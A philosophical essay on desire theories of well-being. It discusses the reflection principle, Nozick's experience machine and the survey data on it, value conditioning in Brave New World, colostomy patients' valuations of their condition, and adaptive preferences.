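Van Fraassen's original defence was a "Dutch book" argument, which shows that a bookmaker could guarantee a profit from anyone who violates the principle. Suppose a man thinks that the home team has a 50 per cent chance of winning tomorrow, whether or not he gets drunk tonight. But he knows that if he does get drunk, he will be 90 per cent confident that they will win. He now agrees that, if he gets drunk, he will sell the bookmaker for 50 pence a ticket that pays £1 if the team wins. Once drunk, he happily buys it back for 90 pence. So if he gets drunk he loses 40 pence, whatever the team does. To make him lose even if he stays sober, the bookmaker also sells him a ticket this evening that pays 40 pence if he gets drunk. If he puts the chance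 of getting drunk at one in four, he will think 10 pence a fair price. If he stays sober, he loses that 10 pence. If he gets drunk, the 40 pence he collects cancels his loss on the first ticket, and he is still down the 10 pence he paid for the second.

Nobody would conclude that the man should be 90 per cent confident while sober. *Diachronic Dutch Books* says the betting argument gives the wrong result here, since the counterexamples show that people can violate reflection without being incoherent. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) traces the fault to dubious assumptions about people's infallibility. Without those assumptions, people who violate reflection face no sure loss as long as their degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability and they revise them by conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. People who revise them in some other way do face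 a sure loss. The drinker's confidence jumps without new evidence about the team, so the drink's effect on him is to blame for the loss of his 10 pence, not his sober opinion. Spohn (2023) treats it as well known that the reflection principle holds only under restrictions.

In 1989 Rabinowicz suggested that a betting argument might support conditional reflection for preferences too. He later explained why it could not help Hare. The drinker's guaranteed loss is 40 pence multiplied by the probability he assigns to getting drunk, so if that probability is zero he loses nothing. Hare's argument depends on role reversals in which the teacher occupies exactly the position John actually occupies, and the probability of such a reversal is zero. A betting argument has more chance of working for situations that might actually arise, such as getting drunk or hearing the Sirens, but reflection for beliefs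 runs into counterexamples in those situations.

Whether I should defer to my other self also depends on what that self is an expert in. Someone who has slept on a mattress for a year knows better than I do whether it is comfortable, and I would do well to defer to them about that. The sadist may know better than I do what it is like to enjoy hurting people, but it does not follow that the sadist is a better judge of whether the victim should suffer.

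### Fanatics, distant concerns and later selves

Gibbard, who Hare said "gets me right", raised a difficulty about *external* preferences, which are preferences for things other than one's own experiences, such as Cheops' wish for a big funeral. As Rønnow-Rasmussen reports the argument, Gibbard assumed that conditional reflection does not extend to all such preferences, so a rational person could know about some of them without coming to share them. If such preferences count in moral thinking, two fully rational thinkers may disagree, which Hare had denied. If they do not count, Hare loses one of his arguments against fanatics and has a weaker explanation of why we should keep promises to the dying. Gibbard thought it an empirical question whether any rational preferences are exceptions to the principle, while Hare insisted that it was a matter of meaning. Hare left external preferences out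 of his theory for the time being, but said that it seemed to require including them.

Hajdin thought that Hare could exclude external preferences without any special rule. Suppose a man prefers that other people not engage in homosexual acts, even if he never hears about them. He could not tell a world in which they do from one in which they don't. If I imagine being him and still find a difference, I must be using knowledge that he lacks. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that the man has the preference whether or not he ever feels its frustration, and that by conditional reflection I acquire a matching preference simply by imagining that I have his. Their disagreement goes back to Hare's two grounds for the principle. Hajdin has a good case if I acquire a preference by knowing what someone's experience is like. But if I acquire it by calling the man "I" and so taking his side, it should not matter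 whether he ever finds out.

Hare's treatment of fanatics changed once he had adopted conditional reflection. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he discussed a case in which A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B judges that he ought to imprison A, he is committed to prescribing that C should imprison him, and most people in B's position would give up the judgment. A fanatic who believes that debtors deserve a hard time might accept prison for himself, and in 1963 Hare had no further argument to give him. Hare later treated ideals as preferences like any others, which count according to their strength and how many people share them. Conditional reflection implies that a fanatic who fully knows how much each debtor dreads prison must have an equally strong preference against going there in that debtor's place. The fanatic can keep the ideal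 only if it outweighs all these preferences together, which Hare thought possible but unlikely.

To escape the argument again under Daskal's restriction, the fanatic would have to count the debtors' plain wish to avoid misery as an error. He could say that debtors who object to prison fail to see what they deserve, and correct their prescriptions accordingly. But most of what they dread is the cold, the boredom and the separation from their children, which they would dread whatever they believed about desert. Daskal thinks that Hare's reply to the fanatic can still help to defend the restricted argument in some cases.

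Hare's rule of prudence, which favours then-for-then preferences over now-for-then ones, deals with conflicts between present and later selves. The smoker whose present preferences reflect his next craving wants to smoke when it comes, but he also wants to resist. Unlike the teacher's three preferences, these two conflict because they concern the same situation. Hare called the rule a simplifying assumption and believed he could do without it, and Hajdin remarks that it can easily look ad hoc. Without it, Hare would have to decide whether a preference counts for more when someone holds it for longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if it does, a preference someone had held for years could, oddly, prevail over the opposite preference they have when the time comes to act.

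The rule need not favour untying Ulysses. It aims to satisfy as much as possible of what he wants at each moment, and going to the Sirens would frustrate everything he would otherwise want over many years at home. But if the Sirens kept their listeners alive and enraptured for ever, all his later desires would favour hearing the song. Persson objected that it is imprudent to act on a later preference if one expects it to rest on a more confused or less complete view of things. Hare could answer that he had already excluded preferences that would not survive logic and the facts. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that this is enough, because the same preference may survive in one person and not in another. Ulysses might give up his longing for the song if he considered all the facts today, but keep it if he considered the same facts after the Sirens had changed him.

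## Situations in which the person is deluded

If the Sirens' song only makes Ulysses stop believing Circe, he still wants to hear the song and live. He begs for release because he now thinks the shore is safe. The ropes stop him from getting what he asks for, but they also keep him alive, which he wants as much as ever. A delusion of this kind changes what a person believes about a situation but not what they want for its own sake.

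A happy marriage can involve the same kind of delusion. Suppose an engaged woman tells a friend, "If he ever cheats on me, let me know, however happy I look." She has a desire about a possible situation. Years later her husband has an affair and hides it well, and she is happy. She wants her husband to be faithful, for its own sake, and he is not. Yet when the friend hints that something is wrong, the woman tells her to stop gossiping and says she wants the marriage to go on exactly as it is.

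She asks for this, and wants the marriage to go on as it is, because she falsely believes her husband is faithful. If she learned the truth, she would stop wanting the marriage to go on as it is, but she would still want a faithful husband. She also wants to be happy, and she may love this man whatever he has done, so some of her basic desires count in favour of the marriage. But her desire for fidelity counts against it, just as it would have on the day she spoke to her friend.

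### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a much more thorough delusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) quotes the passage, in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are in fact floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You choose the experiences in advance, but once inside you think they are real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also gives Nozick's 1989 version, in which you would enter for the rest of your life. Other people can use the machines too, so nobody needs you to stay outside to help them.

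Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good for us in itself, and against any other theory on which all that matters is how our lives feel from the inside. Desire theories seem safe from his argument, because most people want to live in contact with reality and the machine would not give them that. But this depends on whether they would still want it once inside. Nozick stipulated that people would forget entering the machine, but he did not say whether they would keep this desire.

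Suppose a woman in the machine wants real friends for their own sake. The machine makes her believe that she has them, but she still wants friends and not merely the belief that she has some, just as people outside the machine do when they think they have friends. She has no friends, because nobody else is there, so on the standard account her desire is frustrated. Yet she feels satisfied and would not ask to leave.

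The woman can go on wanting friends even when she thinks she has plenty. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates argues that people desire only what they lack, but he adds that when healthy people say they want health, they mean that they want to keep it. In that sense the woman wants to keep her friends, which she cannot do because they never existed.

Christoph Fehige and Ulla Wessels discuss a version of the machine in which the person inside still prefers reality during the fantasy. Even someone who judges the fantasy by the desires the person has during it then has an objection, because the preference for reality isn't satisfied.

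Suppose that before she enters the machine, the woman scores an ordinary life at 6 and life in the machine at −5 in Bykvist's grid. If the machine changes only her beliefs about which life she is living, her basic desires stay the same inside it, so the lower row is also 6 and −5. The top row and the diagonal then give the same result. Inside, she might say that her life deserves a 9, but she would be scoring the life she thinks she has, with real friends in it. The grid should record her attitude to the life she is actually living, accurately described. Someone who cared little about reality might score the machine at 8 before entering and still do so inside, so both methods would favour the machine.

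Some philosophers doubt that a machine could change people's beliefs so much without changing anything else about them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Belshaw's point that people who know they are nothing special would find it odd to rival Proust as a novelist, so the machine would have to alter their minds drastically to convince them that they did. A more modest programme avoids this problem, because a woman who has made friends before would not find it odd to make a few more.

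### When the machine also removes the wish for reality

Suppose that the machine also removes the woman's wish for real friends, so that she wants only the experience of having them. *The Desire Machine* describes a device that alters desires in this way through minor neurosurgery. If a technician told her the truth, she would not mind and would ask him to leave her connected, whereas she would be horrified if the machine had left her desires alone.

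| | If the machine only deceives her | If it also removes her wish for reality |
|---|---|---|
| **What she wants now for life in the machine** | Real friends | Real friends |
| **What she would basically want there** | Real friends | The experience of having friends |
| **What she would ask for there** | To carry on as before | To carry on as before |

Once she no longer wishes for reality, none of the desires she would have in the machine counts against life there. The only desire that does is her present one to have real friends even if she would stop caring whether they were real. The lower row of the grid might now read 1 and 9, as it did for the drug, so that the machine scores higher on the diagonal but still lower in the top row.

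The machine only has to remove her wish for reality, not make her want to be deceived, because nothing then competes with her wish for pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if someone's desires concern only their own mental states, a desire theory of well-being gives the same results as a theory on which only mental states matter. The machine turns her into such a person. If we judge her life by the desires she has in the machine, we reach the conclusion that Nozick meant his story to discredit.

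The deceived wife could change in the same way without a machine. After twenty years she might want only a peaceful house and pleasant company at dinner. Her husband's affair would then frustrate none of her desires, though it would still go against what she wanted for such a marriage when she spoke to her friend. Many real cases are probably mixed, because people who live with an illusion may gradually lose interest in the truth.

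### Benefiting only from what one is aware of

Some desire theorists hold that a satisfied desire benefits people only if they know it has been satisfied, which would explain why Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's unreported recovery. The paper *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* reports that Heathwood argued in 2006 that people benefit whenever they believe they have what they want, even if they are wrong. On this view, the woman in the machine benefits from friends who don't exist, and the deceived wife benefits from her husband's supposed fidelity. Judging life in the machine by the desires the woman has there could then favour the machine, even if it didn't change her values.

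Heathwood accepts this consequence, since he was trying to bring the best desire theory together with the best form of hedonism. The paper objects that if belief were enough, people who wanted to be better off should deceive themselves whenever that was easier than getting what they wanted. But people who try to improve their lives are usually trying to change the world, not just their own beliefs.

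The paper proposes instead that people benefit from a satisfied desire only while they are aware both that they have what they want and that they want it. Nobody can be aware of something that isn't true, so the woman in the machine gets no benefit from her desire for friends.

The awareness requirement also matters when someone has what they want but believes they don't. Suppose a jealous wife wants a faithful husband and has one, but is convinced that he is cheating on her and asks for a divorce. A desire theory without the requirement may imply that his fidelity is good for her the whole time, while a theory with it implies that his fidelity does her no good until she finds out. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* describes a more extreme case, in which someone has everything they want but believes, on excellent though misleading evidence, that they have none of it. It would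 be strange to say that this miserable person was perfectly well off.

The paper also describes twins, Ann and Beth, who both want the town to refurbish its park, though only Ann is aware that the work is going on. Ann seems better off, and the paper says that only an awareness requirement can explain why. That is too strong, because Ann is presumably pleased about the park, and a hedonist would say that this pleasure makes her better off.

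Another explanation is that people who want something usually also want to know that they have it. The paper's counterexample is a dog that wants its owner home while he is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it cannot want to know that he is home, but it seems no better off until it finds him. For the woman in the machine, this explanation would only make things worse, because the machine would frustrate both her desire for friends and her desire to know that she has them.

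Failing to benefit someone is different from harming them. Suppose the woman's desire for friends has a strength of 5, and outside the machine she would have real friends and know it. Her desire adds 5 to the value of the ordinary life. In the machine, it adds nothing if frustration is harmless when she doesn't notice it, and subtracts 5 if frustration harms her anyway. As far as this desire is concerned, the ordinary life is better by 5 in the first case and by 10 in the second.

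But a lonely woman who knows she has no friends scores −5 outside the machine. If unnoticed frustration is harmless, she scores 0 inside it, so she is better off entering. If unnoticed frustration harms her, she scores −5 in both lives, and her loneliness gives her no reason to enter. So for lonely people it matters a good deal whether a theory requires awareness for harm as well as for benefit.

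An awareness requirement does not provide an objection to the machine that removes the wish for reality, because the woman in it wants only certain experiences and is aware that she wants them and has them.

### What people say they would choose

Nozick expected most people to refuse the machine, and they usually do. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's story to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version of the story, and 71 per cent of their participants refused the machine. These answers are evidence about what people outside the machine want for a life inside it, but they don't show which feature of that life people object to, or what they would want once inside.

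Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that the thought experiment cannot support or refute any theory of well-being because it presupposes a desire theory. Even if that is right, the experiments can provide evidence about what people want.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in a story that Ross (2022) quotes in *A Response to The Experience Machine*. A man called Mr Smith rings your doorbell on a Saturday morning and tells you that someone has connected your brain to an experience machine by mistake, and that all your experiences so far have come from a computer program. You can return to your real life or stay connected. If you stay, he will remove your memory of the conversation.

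The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that De Brigard put the choice to undergraduates who had not studied philosophy. When they were told nothing about their real life, 54 per cent wanted to return to it. When they were told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50 per cent wanted to return, and when they were told that they were in a maximum security prison, 13 per cent did. In a further version, Mr Smith added that real life was not at all like the life they had known, and 59 per cent chose to stay.

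This experiment comes closest to separating what people in the machine would basically want from what they would ask for while deceived, because Mr Smith corrects the false belief before he offers the choice. If the students predicted their reactions accurately, about half would have wanted reality enough to leave. The others may also have wanted reality, but less than they wanted to keep what they had. Anyone who stayed would forget the conversation and be deluded again, and any wish they still had for real friends would remain frustrated.

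De Brigard explained the results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. He also mentions aversion to risk in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). But the groups were small. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) reports 24 students per condition, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent was a single student. The prison result is also weak evidence that people don't care about reality, since someone who cares about it a great deal may still prefer a pleasant illusion to prison.

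Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people who stay may reasonably want to keep the relationships and places they know. When he told a more varied group, from two countries, that leaving meant starting their lives over, 71 per cent chose to stay.

What people would want inside Nozick's experience machine depends partly on why they refuse to enter it. A woman who refuses because she wants to keep her actual friends would still want that once inside, and the machine would frustrate her desire. If she refuses only because she dislikes upheaval, the same dislike would favour staying once she has settled in.

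Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger named Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. About 55 per cent of 77 students said that choosing the machine would be best for Boris himself, compared with the 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine. Several changes to the story produced this difference of about 40 points, and Weijers attributes only 12 of those points to neutralizing the status quo.

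Rowland points out that people who chose the machine for Boris may value reality but think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people recruited online chose reality. They could not answer that the lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference. Even someone who thought reality had only a small chance of mattering would have had a reason to choose it, because Boris would be just as happy. The result therefore suggests that people prefer reality, but it does not show how strongly. The story also leaves out what Boris wants. Respondents may have relied on their own desires about his life, guessed at his, or judged what was good for him without considering anyone's desires.

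Some people who refuse the machine seem not to accept the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was true of 34 per cent of those who refused in Weijers's test of Nozick's version. They worried, for example, that the machine would break down. Such people are expressing a desire about a different situation, in which the machine is unreliable. But if we leave out these 22 or so students and keep everyone who accepted the machine, about 77 per cent of the rest still preferred reality. Among those who chose reality in a study by Guido Löhr (2018), 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople rejected part of the story or added to it.

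Later experiments suggest that real relationships matter a great deal to people. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) gave 140 Americans a story in which they were offered a machine that would simulate enjoyable contact with the people they loved, and 42 per cent accepted. Another 101 people read the same story, except that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach, and 68 per cent accepted. Many people apparently saw less reason to stay in reality if they would lose their relationships either way.

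Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill makes people feel much better but does not distort their perception of the world, so the increase may show that many people object to the delusion. It may also be because a pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes. People also dislike such offers for reasons other than delusion. Inglis (2021) asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was connected to a machine that gave pure pleasure with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent thought it was a good future that we should try to bring about.

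Smith also doubted that people answering a survey could adopt the state of mind of someone really facing such a decision. This is a serious problem for De Brigard's experiment if we treat the answers as predictions of what people would want on learning that they were in a machine. It is less of a problem if we want to know what people now want for that situation, since they can have such a desire without being able to predict how they would react.

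## Situations in which the person's values have been manipulated

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the World State grows people in bottles and conditions them from infancy to want the lives it has planned for them. The lowest castes enjoy dull work, almost everyone enjoys casual sex and undemanding entertainment, and a drug called soma relieves bad moods. The Director of Hatcheries tells students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do". In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley later described this as servitude that people accepted because of "regular doses of chemically induced happiness".

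The woman in the experience machine would be horrified to learn the truth, unless the machine had also changed what she cares about. The citizens of the World State know roughly how the State made them, and they approve. So anyone who judges situations by the desires people would have in them seems forced to admire this society:

1. How good a situation is depends only on people's desires and how far the situation satisfies them.
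2. The desires that count are the ones people would have in that situation.
3. In the manipulated society, everyone strongly wants what they get.
4. So the manipulated society is excellent.

Because of the word "strongly", the State could not get a high score just by dulling people until they wanted nothing. J. J. C. Smart makes this point in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). He suggests that contentment is roughly the absence of unsatisfied desires, and a stone has none. Pleasure also requires satisfied desires. The conditioners therefore have to give people strong desires and then satisfy them. We are to imagine that they always succeed, although in the novel they sometimes fail and the State sends the misfits to islands.

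If the argument succeeds, it applies to nearly any society whose rulers are good enough at conditioning people's desires. A government whose people hate their damp flats could build better flats or condition the people to love damp ones. If the new desires were as strong as the old, both policies would do equally well, and conditioning might be cheaper.

Near the end of the novel, Mustapha Mond, one of the State's Controllers, argues about this with the Savage, a young man who grew up outside the State reading Shakespeare. The Savage thinks pleasure has degraded the citizens. Mond replies that as happy, hard-working consumers they are perfect, unless "you choose some other standard than ours". The Savage answers with a line from *Troilus and Cressida*, "value dwells not in particular will", meaning that a thing can be precious in itself and not only because somebody prizes it.

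That answer rejects subjectivism, but the Savage did not have to reject it. He himself wants nobody to live as these people do. He could have accepted that value depends on what people want and still asked why only the citizens' wants should count. Mond himself does not judge only by the citizens' standard. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", the State's films with physical sensations, and says that stability required giving up high art.

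### The electrode operator

Smart describes a simpler way of making people content. In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and found that some rats would press a lever for hours to stimulate themselves. Smart imagines a man who does his full share of work in an office or factory, then spends a few hours at home stimulating his brain in the same way, with no bad after-effects. The early experiments made this look more far-fetched than it is, because some rats neglected their food. According to Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, those rats had only limited daily sessions in which to choose between eating and stimulation, and the self-starvation disappeared when later experimenters gave rats continuous access to both.

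Smart asks whether all our ethical planning should culminate in a life like the operator's, and answers "Surely not". He assumes that people's ultimate ethical principles depend on their attitudes, so he cannot explain this answer by appealing to some higher human purpose. He explains it by saying that the operator would be perfectly contented, and so might we if we became operators, but "as we are now, we just do not want to become electrode operators". We would be displeased to learn that we had to start tomorrow, even if we knew that we would be satisfied from then on.

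Smart compares this with a cable car he once took up a steep mountain. Halfway up, he fervently wished he had never got in. He had known when he bought the ticket that he would soon feel this way, but he would still have been annoyed if the clerk had refused to sell it to him. The electrodes are the reverse case, since we don't want them now but would want them once we had them. Smart distinguishes being contented in a state from being contented at the prospect of it, which is close to the distinction between a desire in a situation and a desire about it.

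This helps Smart explain why we hesitate to call the operator happy. He thinks that calling someone happy partly expresses a favourable attitude to their state. The speaker must be contented at the prospect of the other person being in that state of mind, and of being in it themselves if the opportunity arose. The word is also partly descriptive, since it would be absurd to call someone happy who was in constant pain. The operator meets the descriptive conditions, but we don't like the prospect of his life.

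If Smart is right, to say that everyone in the World State is happy is already to evaluate the place, so we need not accept the statement as a neutral starting point. Mond can sincerely call the citizens happy and the Savage can sincerely refuse to, even though they agree about how the citizens feel. But people do sometimes call a state happy while disliking it. A woman may say that her brother is very happy in his cult and still want him out of it. Smart allows that G. E. Moore, an earlier Cambridge philosopher, would call a man happy even if Moore thought the man's pleasures were bad. Either way, the argument for the manipulated society depends only on the claim that the citizens have what they want, whether or not we call them happy.

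### Judging the society by what we want now

A subjectivist can reject the argument by judging the World State according to readers' actual desires. Most readers of the novel want people not to live like that, even if those people would love it. The society is bad by the standard of those readers' desires, and this verdict does not rely on any value independent of what people want.

On this method the State cannot raise its score by changing its citizens' values, because the score does not depend on whether they come to approve. Fekete, the chief science officer of a company that measures brain activity, explains why their approval is poor evidence. Fekete uses the word "neuroscaping" for controlling the brain finely enough to shape a person's experience. Someone who asks for relief from anxiety might stop valuing the caution that came with it, and someone who asks to feel less grief might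 come to care less about the person who died. Both might be delighted with the treatment, but Fekete says that such contentment is part of the outcome we have to judge, "not an independent audit of it". Measurements can also mislead, since a device that aims to reduce the distress people report may relieve their distress or just make them less inclined to report it.

We can judge by our actual desires and still take account of what the citizens want. In one scene the Savage throws the workers' soma out of a window, shouting that he has come to set them free, and they attack him. Somebody who shares his hatred of the conditioning may still want these workers to have their soma, now that they depend on it. We can consistently want the State never to condition anyone and also want its victims, if it has done so, to get some of what they crave. The workers' desires then affect our verdict because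 we now want them to get what they want, but their desires don't set the standard for whether the State should have produced such people.

### When the present desires are the defective ones

A citizen of the World State can also judge societies by her actual desires. She finds the word "mother" obscene, thinks it indecent to love one person for years, and dreads old age, so our society does very badly by her standard. If someone offered to take her away and undo her conditioning, she would want to stay as she is. Judging by actual desires therefore stops the State from justifying future conditioning by its results, but it also means that past conditioning determines what should happen next.

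The same thing can happen without a World State. Consider a girl whose family has taught her that reading novels corrupts women and that doubt is a sin. At fifteen she is appalled by the thought of becoming a student who reads what she likes and argues with her father. An addict may find the thought of a sober life unbearably bleak. A boy of eight may want never to become the sort of person who would rather practise the violin than watch television. If a change were for the worse whenever the person opposed it beforehand, then the girl's liberation, the addict's recovery and much of the boy's education would be changes for the worse, however glad they were afterwards.

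Fekete's dilemma is that giving the earlier self an absolute veto would rule out changes that people deliberately seek, but giving the later self the last word would make almost any intervention look successful. The objection to the veto needs qualifying, because people do not normally veto a change they are seeking. The veto causes trouble when people seek a change for one reason but would dislike something else that comes with it. For example, the anxious patient might refuse treatment on learning that she will become careless. The veto also causes trouble when people, like the girl, resist a change that would do them good.

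Fekete's comparison with a toddler explains why better information might not help. A toddler can appreciate a good deal about adults, but cannot judge whether raising a family or doing research makes an adult life worth living. The child lacks both facts and some of the abilities and experiences that make those facts significant. We may be in the same position when we judge the lives of people with abilities far beyond ours. But if this disqualifies us from judging unfamiliar lives, the Controllers can say that we are too inexperienced to judge theirs.

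Someone who judges by actual desires can answer the case of the girl by using the evaluator's desires as the standard, since the evaluator need not be the girl. We want her to read and argue, so by our desires she will be better off at university. This works for us as long as our desires are sound. But the girl's father also judges by his desires, and he is as sure of them as we are of ours.

### How people value life with a colostomy

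Research on colostomy patients lets us compare judgements from inside a condition with judgements from outside it. A colostomy brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen, so that waste collects in a bag. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients by post, 100 of whom had already had the operation reversed and regained normal bowel function. They also surveyed 567 members of the community recruited online.

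Researchers measured how people valued life with a colostomy by the time trade-off method, in which people say how much of their remaining life they would give up to live the rest of it without the condition. A value of 0.84 means that ten years with a colostomy are worth as much to someone as 8.4 years without one. Jeong and Cairns (2016), in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, list the values for each group, from which we can calculate how many of ten years each group would give up.

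| Group | Number surveyed | Value of life with a colostomy | Months out of 120 they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current patients** | 95 | 0.84 | 19 |
| **Former patients** | 100 | 0.64 | 43 |
| **Community members** | 567 | 0.63 | 44 |

The former patients know, or once knew, what the condition is like, yet their valuation is almost the same as the community members'. So outsiders' ignorance of the condition may not fully explain why current patients value it differently. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients may have misremembered their experience, and may instead have applied a theory about how a colostomy must have affected their lives. *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* (2017) gives this some support. On seven of ten scales, including pain, fatigue and physical functioning, women later remembered their quality of life as significantly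 worse than they had reported at the time.

Bad memory is only one possible explanation. The former patients might remember the colostomy well but once again care about normal bowel function as much as they did before the operation. They may also have differed from the current patients from the start, since surgeons cannot reverse every colostomy and not every patient wants a reversal. We cannot tell which explanation is right by comparing valuations. If the explanation is memory, the outsiders and former patients are both misinformed, and we should prefer the current patients' answers. But if values have shifted back, everyone may be well informed and still disagree.

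Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), who co-authored the colostomy study, report in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* that colostomy patients whose moods were similar to other people's would still give up a median of 18 months out of ten years to be rid of the colostomy. These patients had got used to it but still minded having it. The citizens of the World State, by contrast, would give up nothing to escape.

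Loewenstein and Ubel also describe an exercise meant to correct people's forecasts. Participants thought about good and bad events in their past and whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. Afterwards they gave higher estimates of the quality of life of people with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But the exercise had no significant effect on how much time people said they would give up, or what risk of death they would run, to avoid paraplegia, amputation, a colostomy or chronic pain. It changed people's predictions about how they would feel, but apparently not what they wanted for themselves. The exercise may still have had some effect on what they wanted, but the result suggests that ignorance of how well people adapt explains only part of what outsiders want.

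A health service that used the community members' valuation would count sparing someone ten years with a colostomy as equivalent to 3.7 years of healthy life. If it used the current patients' valuation, it would count the same benefit as 1.6 years. If it judged by happiness alone, it might count almost no benefit, and Loewenstein and Ubel point out that a government that did this might treat an increase in paraplegia as no loss. They conclude that neither what people choose nor how happy they feel is an adequate measure by itself, and that policymakers will have to combine the two in ways that depend on the context.

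### Desires about how one's desires should change

People have desires about their future tastes and values. A woman starting a music course cannot know what she will love by the end of it, but she may want her taste to follow wherever careful listening leads. At the start of the course, she wants to hear string quartets in the situation where she comes to love them that way. In the situation where the tutor instead makes her love them by slipping a pill into her coffee, she wants someone to restore her old taste. She judges both situations by her actual desires, but those desires don't require her taste to stay as it is.

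An addict who wishes to be free of his craving has a second-order desire that counts in favour of recovery, even on mornings when he can't face life without the drug. An anxious patient may want less anxiety, but only if she stays careful. So when we judge by actual desires, we can consult what people want about how they change as well as where they end up. If we do, we will condemn the World State and approve of much education and treatment.

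What people want afterwards is less useful for telling these cases apart. Loewenstein and Ubel suggest that a wine connoisseur may get less pleasure from a typical glass than a novice does, but that most connoisseurs would not have themselves reprogrammed to enjoy cheap wine again. This doesn't by itself show that learning about wine was an improvement, since the citizens of the World State wouldn't give up their tastes either. Unlike them, though, the connoisseur wanted to learn.

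Desires about one's own desires do not help the girl whose family taught her that doubt is a sin, because her family shaped those desires along with the rest. She wants her values never to change, least of all through reading and argument. The World State could do the same by making its citizens long for more thorough conditioning. If its engineers then provided it, the citizens would get exactly the kind of change they wanted.

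These desires also don't help with small children, who have few or none of them. Fekete imagines parents who make their child unusually compliant, fiercely competitive or indifferent to social disapproval. Ordinary upbringing already does some of this, more slowly. Fekete holds that neither the parents' good intentions nor the child's eventual approval is enough to show that the choice served the child's interests. Approval is especially weak evidence when the child has been made compliant, since such a child is likely to approve of whatever the parents did.

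For adults, Fekete proposes to keep the question open. The results of each step should inform the next, the person should remain able to reconsider disagreements between their earlier and later selves, and nobody should continue an intervention that the person refuses. This does distinguish a good education from conditioning. A graduate who has come to love philosophy can still wonder whether it was a waste of time, whereas the World State tries to produce people who will never wonder about anything important. But we value being able to reconsider, and the girl's father does not. The rule about refusal also concerns what others may do to a person rather than which outcome is better, since it may be wrong to force treatment on the addict even if he would be much better off for it.

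### Desires formed in the right way

We might disqualify the citizens' desires because of where they came from, instead of asking whose point of view to take. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences *adaptive*. People unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have, which reduces their frustration. He thought that a utilitarian who simply counts satisfied preferences cannot handle the fox's case well, because if the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him does not seem to make him worse off.

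Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires, for example by learning to enjoy what they can afford. He also distinguished it from learning. Suppose a man who has always preferred the country moves to a city and comes to prefer the city. If he would prefer the country again as soon as he moved back, his preference is probably following his circumstances, whereas a preference based on what he learned about cities should last after the move. By this test, the colostomy patients' valuations look more like adaptation, since those who got their normal bowel function back valued the condition about as low as people who had never had it. But the test assumes that people remember what they learned, which Smith and colleagues doubt.

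The fox stopped wanting the grapes because his own mind was protecting him from frustration. The World State's citizens never wanted what they lack, and other people planned their contentment. Elster treated manipulation separately for this reason. But a theory that disqualifies the fox's new preference because of its origin could easily disqualify the citizens' preferences too.

Philosophers after Elster applied the idea to people living in poverty and under oppression. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural India who seemed to feel no anger about lacking clean water until a government programme taught them to see it as something they could demand. It would be perverse to conclude that the water mattered only once the programme had started, but also odd to ignore the women's later anger just because a government had encouraged it.

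An account of the right way to form desires must therefore rule out the fox and the hatchery without ruling out the women's programme. A ban on outside influence would disqualify nearly every desire, because parents, schools, friends and advertisements shape most of what people want. A ban on adjusting to limits would also rule out too much. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has adapted her desires to what she can do, but her pleasure in swimming seems no less valuable for that. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argued that we can have good reason to pursue such preferences as long as we would endorse them on reflection. But a thoroughly conditioned citizen would also endorse hers, so this condition does not rule out the hatchery.

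Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), looks at the content of such preferences as well as their history. She finds a preference worrying when it goes against a person's basic flourishing and the person formed it in conditions bad for flourishing. Her account gives sensible verdicts about clean water, but a subjectivist cannot simply adopt it, because flourishing seems to be good for people whether or not they want it.

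If we disqualify all of the citizens' conditioned desires, their society gets no score rather than a bad one, like the drugged life once we remove its row from the grid. To call the society bad, we need somebody's desires against it, and if the conditioning is perfect, these will have to be the desires of outsiders. Disregarding what oppressed people say they want because oppression made them want it also treats their wishes as worthless, as their oppressors already have.

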